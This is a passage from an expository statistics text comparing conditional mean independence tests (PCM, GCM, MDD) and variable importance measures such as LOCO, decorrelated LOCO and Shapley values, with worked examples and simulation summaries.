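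The estimated noise variance in step 5 can be negative or close to zero, which would give a few cases enormous weight, so the algorithm replaces negative values with zero and then adds a constant where necessary. Analysts can also skip estimating the variance and set it to 1, but this usually reduces power. If the lasso sets the coefficient on X to exactly zero, f̂ contains nothing to test and the procedure never rejects, so Lundborg and colleagues recommend leaving that coefficient unpenalised.

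The result depends on which random split is used, so they repeat the procedure with several splits (six in their simulations) and average the values of T. Comparing the average with 1.645 usually keeps the type I error below 5%, because an average varies less than a single statistic, though this is not guaranteed for every possible dependence between the splits. A threshold of 2.06 would guarantee an error of at most 5% in large samples, but they find it too conservative.

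### Why dividing zero by zero does no harm

When ψ = 0, the gap D is zero, so f̂ approaches zero as the sample grows. The average product and its standard error then both approach zero, which resembles the problem that made the paired t-test fail. A linear model shows why the PCM avoids that problem.

Suppose that the analyst uses least squares throughout and sets the noise variance to 1. The learned function is then β̂X plus a linear function of Z, where β̂ is the estimated coefficient on X from the learning half. Step 6 removes the linear function of Z and leaves β̂ times the residual of X. Each product in step 8 is therefore β̂Rᵢ, where Rᵢ is the product that the GCM would use. The average of these products is β̂R̄, and their standard deviation is |β̂|s, so

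T = √n β̂R̄ / (|β̂| s) = sign(β̂) · √n R̄ / s,

where n is the number of cases in the testing half. The size of β̂ cancels. It makes no difference whether β̂ is 0.03 or 0.00003, and only its sign remains. The sign comes from the learning half, so it is independent of the GCM statistic in the testing half. That statistic is approximately standard normal, and it remains so if an independent coin toss decides its sign.

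With flexible methods, f̂ is a function instead of one coefficient, and the cancellation is less exact. Lundborg and colleagues prove that T is still approximately normal if the product of the two mean squared errors from steps 6 and 7 is small compared with 1/n. They measure the error in step 6 relative to the variance of f̂ that remains after removing Z, because a small absolute error could still be large relative to a small f̂.

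In a general nonparametric setting, this accuracy requires the regressions on Z to have more smooth derivatives than half the number of covariates in Z. That means about four derivatives for seven covariates and more than ten for 20. Having more than ten is hard to defend, so with 20 covariates the analyst usually has to rely on a simpler structure, such as a sum of separate curves or a few relevant covariates.

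The proof also needs a condition on how the regressions in the testing half use their own data. This condition holds if there is conditional independence or if the regression of Y on Z changes little when one case is removed. Splitting the data into four parts would avoid the condition, but Lundborg and colleagues advise against it because the parts become too small.

### Sample size in the running example

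In the running example, where ψ = 0.19, the noise variance is always 1, so the best f is the gap D = X − 0.9Z. The residual of Y is D + ε, and the product for one case is

(D + ε)D = D² + εD.

Its mean is ψ = 0.19. D is normal with variance 0.19, so D² has variance 2(0.19)² = 0.0722. The term εD has variance 0.19 and is uncorrelated with D², so the product has variance 0.2622.

As before, 80% power at the one-sided 5% level requires a mean 2.487 standard errors above zero. If the conditional means are known, the testing half therefore needs

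0.2622 × 2.487² / 0.19² ≈ 45 cases.

Setting aside an equal number for learning gives a total of about 90, compared with 1,660 for the test with separate halves.

Little needs to be learned from the learning half in this example, because a linear model has only one coefficient on X. With 45 cases, least squares gets the sign of that coefficient wrong about 0.2% of the time, which barely affects the power. A more complicated relationship would take more data to learn.

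The GCM uses all the cases for testing and needs only about 57 cases, even though it has to be two-sided. It does better here because X − E[X | Z] happens to be the best possible f. The next table repeats the calculation with smaller coefficients on X.

| ψ | GCM, two-sided | PCM, half for learning | Separate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 57 | 90 | 1,660 |
| 0.019 | 430 | 680 | 140,000 |
| 0.0019 | 4,150 | 6,540 | 13,700,000 |

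When ψ falls by a factor of 10, the GCM and the PCM need roughly 10 times as many cases, while the test with separate halves needs about 100 times as many. For small ψ, the variance of the product is close to ψ times the noise variance. With m testing cases and noise variance 1, the mean is ψ/√(ψ/m) = √(mψ) standard errors above zero, so the test can detect ψ of order 1/n. Lundborg and colleagues prove this for linear models, where a t-test designed for the purpose could improve on it only by a constant factor.

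Without a linear model, no test can do as well. If the regressions have s smooth derivatives and there are d covariates in total, the smallest ψ that a test can reliably detect shrinks like n^(−4s/(4s+d)). With s = 2 and d = 2, this is n^(−0.8), or about 0.0006 for 10,000 cases, ignoring constants. A version of the PCM that uses splines and splits the data into four parts achieves this rate.

### How the PCM performed in simulations

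Lundborg and colleagues estimated rejection rates from 2,500 simulated data sets per setting, at the 5% level. They first used additive models, which fit a separate smooth curve for each covariate, with 250, 500 and 1,000 cases and seven independent normal covariates in Z. Under the null hypothesis,

X = sin(2πZ₁) + 0.1ξ and Y = sin(2πZ₁) + ε,

where ξ and ε are independent standard normal variables. X and Y have a correlation of 0.57, all of it due to Z₁, so any test that fails to learn the rapid oscillation will reject too often. A kernel-based test of conditional independence and the default p-value of the additive model had the worst over-rejection, and a weighted GCM also rejected somewhat too often. The PCM with a single split was close to 5% in the larger samples, and the version with six splits was below 5%.

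They then gave X a real effect in three settings. In two of them, X = sin(2πZ₁) + ξ, and the outcome contains either 0.2X² (ψ = 0.16) or the interaction 0.4X²Z₂ (ψ = 0.64). In the third, the outcome contains 0.4X², and the distribution of X makes the covariance of X and Y zero at every value of Z (ψ = 0.24). The average covariance that the ordinary GCM tests is zero in all three settings.

The PCM and the test with separate halves had good power for both versions of the squared effect. The weighted GCM had little power when the covariance was zero at every Z. For the interaction, the PCM had some power in the larger samples, even though an additive model cannot learn an interaction. The power came from step 5, where dividing by the estimated noise variance makes f̂ non-additive.

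A harder set of simulations used random forests and 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 cases. Under the null hypothesis, the standard deviation of the noise was 1.5 when X was positive and 0.5 otherwise, so X affected the spread of Y but not its mean. The PCM with six splits rejected slightly less than 5% of the time, and the test with separate halves rejected far less often than that. All the other methods, including the PCM with a single split, rejected too often, though less so with larger samples.

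The effects in this set were much smaller, and only the PCM had good power across the settings. When the outcome contained 0.04X² and X was normal given Z, ψ was 0.0096, less than 1% of the noise variance. With known conditional means and 10,000 cases, this ψ would be about 0.2 standard errors above zero for the test with separate halves, while the mean product for the PCM would be about 6 standard errors above zero. Even with 40,000 cases, the test with separate halves would have only about 10% power.

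### Using every case: martingale difference divergence

The PCM pays for its flexibility by setting aside half of the data. The test of Lee and Zhang needs no split, because it checks the residual against a whole family of functions at once instead of learning one. Let e = Y − μ(Z) be the residual, and let W contain both X and Z. Their measure, the martingale difference divergence (MDD), compares pairs of cases:

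MDD² = −E[e e′ ‖W − W′‖],

where e′ and W′ belong to a second, independently drawn case and ‖W − W′‖ is the distance between the two sets of covariates. If X affects the mean of Y, cases with similar covariates tend to have residuals of the same sign, and distant cases tend to have residuals of opposite signs. The product e e′ is then lower at larger distances, and the minus sign makes the measure positive. It is zero exactly when conditional mean independence holds, provided that some averages are finite.

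For example, suppose X is 1 or −1 with equal probability and there are no other covariates. The average residual is c when X = 1 and −c when X = −1. Two random cases have the same X half the time, so their distance is 0. Otherwise their distance is 2, and the average product of their residuals is −c². So MDD² = −(½ × 2 × (−c²)) = c², which is also the value of ψ.

In general, MDD² and ψ differ. Multiplying all the covariates by 10 multiplies MDD² by 10 but leaves ψ unchanged, so MDD² is not a substitute for ψ as a measure of importance. The units also affect the power of the test, because a covariate with a very large scale can dominate the distances. Standardising the covariates first is therefore sensible, as Lee and Zhang do in their analysis of life expectancy in 130 countries.

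The procedure is:

1. Regress Y on a set of simple functions of Z by least squares, using all the cases, and keep the fitted values and residuals.
2. Estimate MDD² from the residuals and the distances between all pairs of cases. Multiply the estimate by n to get the test statistic.
3. Multiply each residual by its own random draw from a standard normal distribution, and add the result to the fitted value to create an artificial outcome.
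4. Repeat steps 1 and 2 with the artificial outcomes.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several hundred times, and reject ψ = 0 if the original statistic exceeds the 95th percentile of the artificial ones.

Steps 3 to 5 are a wild bootstrap. The random multipliers have mean zero, so the mean of the artificial outcomes depends only on Z, and the null hypothesis is true for them. Under the null hypothesis, the test statistic has a skewed distribution that depends on the data, like the chi-squared distribution in the example of the squared mean. Lee and Zhang use the bootstrap to approximate this distribution directly instead of trying to make the statistic normal. Like the PCM in a linear model, the test can detect values of ψ of order 1/n if the shape of the effect stays the same as it shrinks. It is less suited to effects that oscillate quickly with X, for which tests based on local smoothing can be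 more powerful.

The main restriction is the assumption that the error is independent of the covariates. Multiplying each residual by a random number preserves its size, so the bootstrap may tolerate unequal noise in practice. The theory for a similar bootstrap test from 2003 allows for unequal noise. But Lee and Zhang prove no such result, and the errors in all four of their simulation examples are independent of the covariates. The PCM has better support for medical costs or insurance claims, where groups with higher averages usually have more variable outcomes.

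They compared their test with four others, but not with the PCM, on 500 simulated data sets per setting. In one example, X = Z + U₂ and Y = Z + rX + U₁, where Z, U₁ and U₂ are independent standard normal variables. The next table gives the rejection rates at the 5% level for samples of 200 cases.

| Test | r = 0 (null hypothesis true) | r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| MDD with wild bootstrap, 10 basis functions | 5.6% | 89.8% |
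| MDD with wild bootstrap, 50 basis functions | 8.4% | 83.4% |
| MDD test that assumes a linear reduced regression | 1.6% | 78.8% |
| Partial MDD with permutations | 41.4% | 99.6% |
| Local smoothing test | 7.8% | 58.0% |
| Boosted trees with data splitting | 20.2% | 60.4% |

The partial MDD test also rejects 41.4% of the time when X is irrelevant, so its 99.6% rejection rate is not real power. The measure it is based on can be positive even when ψ = 0.

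The example is simple enough that we can calculate the power of the missing tests. With r = 0.25, ψ is 0.0625. If the regressions are linear and accurately estimated, the GCM has about 92% power with 200 cases, the PCM with one split about 76%, and the test with separate halves about 9%. The 89.8% power of Lee and Zhang's test is therefore close to what the GCM could achieve, even though their test does not assume a linear effect.

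Across all four examples, its rejection rate under the null hypothesis ranged from 3.6% to 8.4% at the 5% level. At the 1% level it reached 3.6%, so very small p-values from this test call for some caution. The analyst has to choose only the number of basis functions. Too few leave part of the effect of Z in the residuals, and too many can make the test reject too often in small samples. The usual methods for choosing this number are designed for accurate prediction and may select fewer than the theory requires.

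The test with boosted trees in the last row comes from Cai and colleagues. It uses one part of the data to train a model that predicts the reduced regression's residuals from all the covariates, then checks on the other part whether the predictions are too large to be due to chance. It needs only two regressions, whereas the PCM needs five. However, the theory requires the training part to be large enough that the trained model's errors are negligible.

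With 200 cases and 80% of them used for training, only 40 remain for testing. The basic version of the test then rejects when the mean squared difference between the predictions and the average residual exceeds 3.84/40, or about 10%, of the residual variance. Boosted trees trained on 160 cases could easily produce differences that large from noise alone, which may explain the 20.2% rejection rate.

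### Generative networks

Instead of choosing one function f, an analyst can use a kernel, which compares cases through a very rich set of functions. Each function needs an estimate of its mean given Z, and running a separate regression for every one would be impossible. *Doubly Robust Conditional Independence Testing with Generative Neural Networks* (2024) instead trains a neural network to generate artificial values of X for a given Z. Averaging any function over these values estimates its conditional mean. A second network does the same for Y. The usual alternative, kernel regression, may converge slowly when Z has many dimensions.

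That test is for conditional independence, which is a stronger condition than ψ = 0. *Testing Conditional Mean Independence Using Generative Neural Networks* (2025) adapts the approach to the hypothesis ψ = 0. Its measure covers a set of functions f rich enough to approximate every function of X and Z with a finite mean square, so it lacks the GCM's blind spot. It also subtracts from each f its mean given Z, for the same reason as step 6 of the PCM. Lee and Zhang object that the method can be slow and sensitive to the network settings, and that it still requires splitting the data. It is most attractive when X or Z has many dimensions and there is enough data to train a generator.

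### How efficient LOCO is compared with the GCM

Zheng and Raskutti, in *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency*, compare LOCO and the GCM by the standard deviation of each estimate divided by its mean. An estimate stands out more clearly from zero when this ratio is smaller. They define relative efficiency as the square of LOCO's ratio divided by the square of the GCM's. A value of 3 means LOCO needs three times as many cases as the GCM for its estimate to stand out as clearly.

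They derive it for three classes of model. In a linear model with coefficient β on X and noise variance σ², let ξ be the residual of X given Z. The relative efficiency is

(Var(ξ²) + 4σ²E[ξ²]/β²) / (Var(ξ²) + σ²E[ξ²]/β²).

This ratio is always greater than 1, whatever the correlation between X and Z. It approaches 1 when the noise is negligible and 4 when the noise dominates. In the running example it is (0.0722 + 0.76)/(0.0722 + 0.19), or about 3.2. The factor of 4 arises because the difference between two squared errors contains 2εD, while the residual product contains εD, and doubling the noise term quadruples its variance.

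For additive models, the result depends on the shape of the effect. Zheng and Raskutti's exact condition involves fourth moments, but when the effect is weak compared with the noise, the relative efficiency is simply four times the squared correlation between ξ and D. The GCM is then more efficient if that correlation is above 0.5 or below −0.5. The next table gives this value for a normal X with variance 1 that is independent of Z.

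| Effect of X on the outcome | Squared correlation of ξ and D | Relative efficiency, weak effect |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 4 |
| sin(X) | 0.85 | 3.4 |
| X², if X has mean 1 | 0.67 | 2.7 |
| X³ | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| X⁵ | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| X², if X has mean 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the rows except the third assume that X has mean 0. The GCM quickly gains power against X² as the centre of X's distribution moves away from the turning point, so it will still have some power against many U-shaped effects in real data. The row for X⁵ is an exception to Zheng and Raskutti's claim that the GCM is more efficient for odd powers in general. This has little practical importance, since LOCO is more efficient only when the noise variance is more than about 3,400 times ψ.

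The third class is the single-index model, Y = η(b) + ε, where b is a weighted sum of the covariates and η is an unknown function. The result for linear models holds approximately if η always rises or always falls and is close enough to a straight line over the relevant range.

These comparisons probably understate the GCM's advantage as a test, because they use the variance of the paired LOCO difference, and every correction that makes the paired test valid at ψ = 0 reduces its power.

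In simulations with gradient boosted trees, 1,000 cases and 20 covariates, eight of them relevant, the two methods performed similarly for a linear outcome. For an additive outcome, the GCM found more of the relevant covariates but had no signal for the two with symmetric effects, X₁² and cos(4X₂). For an outcome that depended on interactions, neither method found many of the relevant covariates. Another simulation added a covariate with no effect of its own but a correlation of up to 0.9 with a relevant one. The GCM found the relevant covariate at every correlation, while LOCO was more sensitive to the correlation and made more false discoveries. LOCO also did worse when the covariates had heavy tails.

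Zheng and Raskutti then used each method to select covariates for predicting the logarithm of the price of 1,863 Airbnb listings in Quebec City. The mean squared errors of the resulting models, averaged over five folds, were:

| Learning method | Covariates selected by the GCM | Covariates selected by LOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.334 | 0.337 |
| Gradient boosted trees | 0.251 | 0.296 |
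| Neural network | 0.289 | 0.323 |

For boosted trees, the GCM's selection reduced the error by 15%. On a second data set, with 4,999 people and a productivity score as the outcome, the differences were at most about 1%. Lower prediction error does not show that the GCM is better at separating relevant covariates from irrelevant ones, because the GCM generally selected more covariates. With enough data, including a few irrelevant covariates in a flexible model often increases its error only a little, while leaving out a relevant one often increases it a lot.

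LOCO needs fewer model fits than the GCM or PCM to screen all the covariates one at a time. With p covariates, it takes p + 1 fits because every comparison uses the same full model, while the GCM takes 2p. For 20 covariates, that is 21 fits against 40. The PCM can share its full regression and noise variance estimate across covariates but needs three more regressions for each one, so with six splits it takes 6 × (2 + 3 × 20) = 372 fits.

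### Which method to use

A residual-based test is usually better than LOCO for deciding whether X matters at all. The PCM with several splits is a sensible default when the analyst relies on machine learning and does not know the shape of the effect, or when X is a group of covariates. The GCM is simpler and more powerful if X is a single covariate whose effect mostly goes in one direction. The test of Lee and Zhang avoids the drawbacks of splitting when there are a few hundred cases, a smooth dependence on a few covariates in Z, and noise of roughly constant size.

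None of these tests measures how much X improves the prediction. T grows with the sample size, so it may be large because X is important or because there is a lot of data. The average covariance behind the GCM is in units of X times units of Y, and it can be zero for a very useful covariate. The clinic could use the PCM to find out whether the blood test adds any information about future blood pressure, but it would need LOCO to decide whether the improvement is worth the price.

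An analyst who needs both answers can report the PCM p-value together with the LOCO estimate and its interval. The two may seem to disagree when ψ is small. In the running example with ψ = 0.0019 and 6,540 cases, the PCM rejects 80% of the time. The paired LOCO estimate has a standard error of about 0.0011 even if both conditional means are known, so a typical interval would run from just below zero to 0.004. If the PCM rejects, the test has shown that X matters, and the interval gives a rough upper limit on how much, although the limit is unreliable this close to zero. Lundborg and colleagues suggest combining the PCM with LOCO to obtain intervals valid for every value of ψ, but leave this as an open problem.

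## Reading LOCO when covariates are correlated

The value of ψ depends on how well Z predicts X, as well as on how the outcome depends on X. The earlier formula for a linear model, with coefficient β on X, separates the two influences:

ψ = β² · E[(X − E[X | Z])²].

The second factor is the variance of X that Z does not explain. For two standard normal covariates with correlation ρ, it equals 1 − ρ². In the table, the coefficient and the noise variance are both 1, and the last column is the standard error of the least-squares coefficient with 1,000 cases.

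| Correlation | Coefficient on X | ψ | Standard error of the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.0199 | 0.22 |

The LOCO parameter ψ depends on how correlated the covariates are, which Verdinelli and Wasserman call "correlation distortion". Correlation changes ψ itself, so a larger sample does not undo the effect. The regression coefficient, by contrast, stays the same and only becomes harder to estimate.

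X can be redundant given Z even when its correlation with each covariate in Z is low. If X is the sum of ten independent covariates in Z with equal variances, its correlation with each is only 0.32, but Z determines X completely, so the LOCO importance of X, ψ, is zero.

Correlation can also raise ψ. For Y = X²Z + ε, with X and Z standard normal,

ψ = 2(1 − ρ²)(1 + 5ρ²),

which rises from 2 at ρ = 0 to 3.6 at ρ = 0.63, then falls to 1.9 at ρ = 0.9. When the covariates are correlated, X tends to be far from zero in the same cases as Z, and in those cases a small change in X has a large effect on the outcome.

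Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, study linear models with p equally correlated covariates. Each covariate is the sum of its own standard normal variable and Δ times each of the other covariates' variables. Their formula is

√ψ = |β| (1 − Δ) √(1 + c),

where c is the share of the removed coefficient that each remaining covariate takes over. Since c is at most 1/(p − 1), √ψ falls roughly in proportion to 1 − Δ. They found c by simulation and left its formula as a conjecture, but c is simply the coefficient on each remaining covariate in a regression that predicts the removed one. With three covariates, β = 1 and Δ = 0.5, c is 0.45 and ψ is 0.36.

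They also show that the absolute value of a regression coefficient's t-statistic is √ψ times √((n − 1)/Var(ε)). LOCO therefore ranks the covariates of a linear model by the absolute values of their t-statistics, whereas permutation importance ranks them by their coefficients. In simulations with linear regression, the formula for √ψ was accurate except in small samples, where the estimates were too high. Random forests followed the same trend, but their LOCO values were too low when Δ was small and too high when it was large.

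### Why the small value is both correct and misleading

Suppose the clinic's blood test has a correlation of 0.99 with current blood pressure, and both are scaled as in the table. Buying the test would reduce the expected squared error by 0.0199, so the clinic would be right to treat it as nearly redundant.

A researcher might wrongly conclude from the same small ψ that the outcome hardly depends on the test result. Among patients with the same current blood pressure, a result one unit higher still goes with an outcome one unit higher. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that a small ψ is technically correct in such cases, but worry that users will make this mistake.

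Du and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different goals. When analysts select, acquire or compress covariates, shared information is redundant, so ψ measures what they need. Analysts who want to explain which measurements carry the predictive signal may instead want to credit several covariates that carry the same signal.

If X and Z are identical, the equations Y = X + Z + ε, Y = 2X + ε and Y = 2Z + ε describe the same data, so no sample is enough to determine the coefficient on X or Z.

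### Removing correlated covariates together

When X and Z are identical and Y = X + Z + ε, removing either one does not make predictions worse because the other has the same values, so each has ψ = 0. Removing both leaves only a constant prediction, so the pair has ψ = Var(2X) = 4. Morzywołek and colleagues note that the same happens when the target is the variation in a treatment effect.

*iLOCO* (2025) proposes a score for finding such pairs, which adds the two individual importances and subtracts the importance of the pair. A strongly negative score indicates important, correlated covariates, and a positive score indicates an interaction. In the running example with correlation 0.9, the score is 0.19 + 0.19 − 3.8 = −3.42. However, the effects of correlation and interaction on the score can cancel. If Y = XZ + ε, where X and Z are standard normal with correlation ρ, the score is 1 − 3ρ²,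 which is zero when ρ is about 0.58.

The analyst should choose the groups before looking at their importances. Ten covariates already form 45 pairs, so searching them for a significant result invites false rejections, and the estimate for the best-looking pair would tend to be too high. There are three safer ways to choose groups:

- Use subject knowledge, for example by grouping all measurements from one laboratory test.
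- Cluster the covariates by their relationships to each other, without using the outcome.
- Form the groups on one part of the data and estimate their importance on another.

Williamson and colleagues caution that when the data determine the groups, preserving the coverage of the intervals takes further work. Clustering by correlation can also miss relevant groups. Du and colleagues give the example of a symmetric variable U and its square, which are uncorrelated. If the outcome depends only on U², removing U² loses nothing because U determines it, and removing U loses nothing because U² remains, so both have ψ = 0 even though together they contain all the signal.

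Grouping correlated covariates often increases power. *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* (2023) recommends it when high correlations cancel the importance of individual covariates. In simulations by Williamson and colleagues, grouping helped mainly in small samples. But a significant result for a group does not show which covariates in it matter.

In *Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction*, Paillard, Collas and colleagues (2025) cluster the covariates into a tree and test every group in it, from the full set down to single covariates, so they don't have to choose one level of grouping. To avoid refitting the model, they replace a group's values with random draws given the other covariates. Each group's adjusted p-value is the largest of its own p-value and those of all the groups that contain it, so a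 group can be significant only if those groups are too.

Multiplying the adjusted p-values by the number of covariates p then controls the chance of any false rejection, provided that the original p-values are valid. The factor p is enough even though the tree has 2p − 1 groups, because a false rejection inside an irrelevant branch requires rejecting the whole branch, and there are at most p separate irrelevant branches. In simulations with 400 cases and 124 covariates, the method controlled false rejections even at high correlations and had at least as much power as testing the covariates individually.

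Paillard and colleagues also divide a group's importance between its two subgroups. If both are clearly important, each keeps its own importance and receives half of the remainder. In the running example, X and Z would each get 0.19 + (3.8 − 0.38)/2 = 1.9. If only one is clearly important, the other keeps its small value according to the paper's text, but the printed formula gives it the whole remainder. Anyone implementing the method should follow the text.

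Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with a group that contains only X, repeatedly adding the covariate most correlated with the group, and plotting ψ against the group's size. In the population, this curve cannot fall. A jump may mean that X shares its information with the new covariate, but it may also mean only that the new covariate has an effect of its own.

### Dividing by the unexplained variance

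Normalised LOCO removes the second factor from the linear formula:

ψ / E[(X − E[X | Z])²].

In a linear model, normalised LOCO equals β² at any correlation below 1. It requires one more regression, of X on Z. Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend it as the simplest and most reliable choice overall, although it can still be too high or too low when the model is not linear. For Y = X²Z + ε, it is 2(1 + 5ρ²), which grows from 2 without correlation to 10.1 at ρ = 0.9. The original ψ is 2 and 1.9 at the same two points, so the division here introduces a distortion that was barely present in ψ.

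The division also magnifies estimation errors. At a correlation of 0.99, the unexplained variance is 0.0199, so an error of 0.01 in ψ changes the normalised value by about 0.5. With identical covariates the measure is 0/0, yet the table in *Feature Importance* lists it as β² for a relevant covariate with exact copies and as zero for an irrelevant one.

Random forests add further bias. Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated a linear outcome with a coefficient of 5 on the covariate of interest and −2 on each of 20 others. The forest's estimate of normalised LOCO fell further below the true value as the correlation increased. They removed most of this bias by first fitting a linear regression and then fitting a forest to its residuals.

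### Decorrelated LOCO

Decorrelated LOCO is the value ψ would have if X and Z were independent, with their separate distributions and the full regression unchanged. Verdinelli and Wasserman define it as

ψ₀ = ∫∫ (μ(x,z) − μ₀(z))² p(x) p(z) dx dz, where μ₀(z) = ∫ μ(x,z) p(x) dx.

The simplest estimate needs no reduced model:

1. Fit the full regression.
2. Combine the X value of each case with the Z values of every other case, and predict the outcome for each combination.
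3. For each Z, average the predictions over all the X values to estimate μ₀(Z).
4. Average the squared differences between the predictions and μ₀(Z).

In a linear model, ψ₀ = β² Var(X). For Y = X²Z + ε, ψ₀ is 2 whatever the correlation between X and Z. Some versions also divide by Var(X), which makes no difference when Var(X) = 1.

Many of the combinations in step 2 hardly ever occur in real data. With a correlation of 0.9, X and Z differ by more than 1.34 in only 0.3% of real cases, but in 34% of the artificial combinations. With a correlation of 0.99, they differ by more than 0.42 in only 0.3% of real cases, but in 76% of the artificial combinations. The model was fitted with almost no data near such combinations, so its predictions for them depend on how the method extrapolates.

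*Feature Importance* shows the effect in a simulation where the outcome is 5W plus noise and another covariate is 3W² plus noise. Values of W near zero therefore never occur with large values of the other covariate, yet step 2 creates many such combinations. The estimate of ψ₀ was far too low. LOCO does not have this problem, because it evaluates both models only on real cases.

Like the plug-in estimate of ψ from squared distances, the estimate of ψ₀ lacks LOCO's protection against small errors in the fitted models. A correction exists, but it weights each case by p(x)p(z)/p(x,z), which requires estimating densities. The correction is least reliable when the covariates are strongly correlated, which is also when analysts most need it.

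Verdinelli and Wasserman also outline a way to weight the cases so that X and Z become approximately independent. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) develops a related idea, decorrelating one covariate at a time from the rest. However, weighting cannot supply combinations of covariate values that are missing from the data.

### Simplifying the regression

An analyst can avoid some of the extrapolation by assuming a simpler form for the full regression. Verdinelli and Wasserman compare three options:

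- Drop every covariate in Z whose correlation with X exceeds a threshold such as 0.5, and compute ordinary LOCO with the rest.
- Assume μ(X,Z) = βX + f(Z), where f can be any function. Then ψ₀ = β² Var(X), and the analyst estimates β by regressing the residuals of Y given Z on the residuals of X given Z.
- Add products of X with the covariates in Z, so that the effect of X can vary with Z.

The last two are semiparametric, because they restrict how X enters the regression but not f. Either can use X, X² and X³ in place of X to allow for a nonlinear effect of X. As in the GCM, the error in β depends on the product of the errors in the two regressions.

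They tested how often each version's intervals contained the true ψ₀, using 10,000 cases and 100 simulated data sets per example. The next table shows the results with additive models for the regressions on Z.

| Outcome, before noise | LOCO | ψ₀ without simplification | Correlated covariates dropped | Semiparametric, no products | Semiparametric, with products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2X³ | 0% | 79% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
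| 2X₁X₂ | 0% | 88% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Curves in X and Z, with X and Z independent | 98% | 20% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 2X² + XZ₁ | 0% | 83% | 0% | 0% | 85% |

Coverage measures how often the intervals contained ψ₀, so LOCO's zeros don't show that it failed to estimate ψ. The two are equal in the third row, where LOCO did much better than the direct estimate of ψ₀. The version with products did best overall, but its coverage was zero in the last example with linear regressions and 30% in the first with random forests. The intervals were also deliberately widened, which may partly explain high coverage.

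Dropping covariates that are correlated with X changes what LOCO measures, because the importance of X then includes predictive power it shares with the dropped covariates. It also misses some cases of strong dependence, since X can be the sum of ten covariates without having a correlation above 0.5 with any of them.

### Shapley importance as an average of LOCO values

Shapley importance comes from a rule in game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Here the members are covariates, and the earnings are the variance that they explain. For a covariate X among d covariates,

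φ(X) = Σ w(S) ψ(X; S), with w(S) = |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!.

The sum runs over every set S of other covariates, |S| is the number of covariates in S, and ψ(X; S) is the fall in squared error from adding X to S. Each ψ(X; S) is the LOCO importance of X in a model that uses only X and the covariates in S. With these weights, the sum is the average fall in squared error from adding X when the covariates are added in random order.

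With two covariates, the Shapley value of X is the average of what X explains alone and what it adds when the other covariate is already included. In the running example, that is (3.61 + 0.19)/2 = 1.9 for each covariate. The two values add up to 3.8, the variance of the full regression, a property called efficiency. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (de Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi, 2024) states this property as the values summing to the value of the full model minus that of the empty model.

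Owen and Prieur favour Shapley importance for dependent inputs. It is never negative, and it gives equal credit to two covariates that determine each other. It also needs only regressions on the observed data, whereas decorrelated LOCO can require the average outcome at combinations of covariates that never occur. For example, if two covariates take only the values (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), decorrelated LOCO would need the average outcome at (1,1). For linear regression, Shapley importance is the same as a measure from 1980 that divides R² among the covariates by averaging over all orders in which they can enter the model.

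### Four cases

Verdinelli and Wasserman argue that Shapley importance does not remove correlation distortion. They use the model

Y = βX₁ + γX₂ + … + γX_d + ε,

where every covariate has variance 1, and ask about the importance of X₁.

| Case | Coefficients | Covariates | LOCO of X₁ | Shapley importance of X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | β ≠ 0, γ = 0 | Independent | β² | β² |
| 2 | β ≠ 0, γ = 0 | Identical | 0 | β²/d |
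| 3 | β = 0, γ ≠ 0 | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | β = 0, γ ≠ 0 | Identical | 0 | (d − 1)²γ²/d |

In case 2, both measures can make X₁ look unimportant, although it is the only covariate with an effect in the equation. Shapley importance divides β² among d copies, so with 100 copies X₁ gets 1% of it. In case 4, X₁ has a coefficient of zero but still receives Shapley importance.

*Feature Importance* gives the last value as γ²d², which is too large. The full regression in case 4 is (d − 1)γX₁, with variance (d − 1)²γ². The importances of all d covariates add up to this variance (efficiency), and identical covariates have equal importance (symmetry). With ten covariates and γ = 1, the total is 81 and the importance of X₁ is 8.1. The printed formula would give 100 for X₁ alone, which is more than the total.

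The correction does not affect the argument that X₁ receives credit despite its zero coefficient. But cases 2 and 4 are weaker evidence than they seem. If β in case 2 equals (d − 1)γ in case 4, the two cases produce the same distribution of data, so no measure based on that distribution could give X₁ a large value in one and zero in the other.

The objection is stronger when the correlation is imperfect. Owen and Prieur consider an outcome that depends only on X, with a second covariate Z whose correlation with X is ρ. The Shapley importances are 1 − ρ²/2 for X and ρ²/2 for Z. At ρ = 0.9, Z receives 0.405, although enough data would show that its coefficient is zero. LOCO assigns 0 to Z and 0.19 to X.

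### Should shared information earn shared credit?

Besides correlation distortion, Verdinelli and Wasserman raise four objections to Shapley importance. Most of the smaller models that Shapley importance averages over predict poorly, and it is unclear why they should affect the importance of X in a good model. They see no reason to expect importances to add up, especially when covariates interact. A Shapley value has no clear meaning, while a LOCO value is the increase in squared error when the analyst drops X. Accurate estimates of Shapley importance may require thousands of refits, because the number of smaller models to sample grows with the number of cases.

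Defenders reply that if two covariates carry the same useful information, giving both zero poorly describes where that information is. On this view, Owen and Prieur's 0.405 is reasonable, because Z alone explains 81% of the variance of the full regression. The additivity also lets an analyst report each covariate's share of the explained variance.

The reply works for describing where predictive information is found, but not for deciding which covariates a model needs. A covariate can have positive Shapley importance even if the outcome is conditionally mean independent of it given the others. This is a problem for de Marchi and colleagues, who want to use refitted models to identify the covariates in the true regression. Refitting is not enough for this if the method then averages over models that leave out relevant covariates.

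*Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) faces the same trade-off. It fits models to small random subsets of the covariates, so a relevant covariate can be selected even if it has an exact copy, because the copy is sometimes absent. But an irrelevant covariate that is correlated with a relevant one can then look weakly relevant. The method's adaptive sampling can help eliminate these irrelevant covariates.

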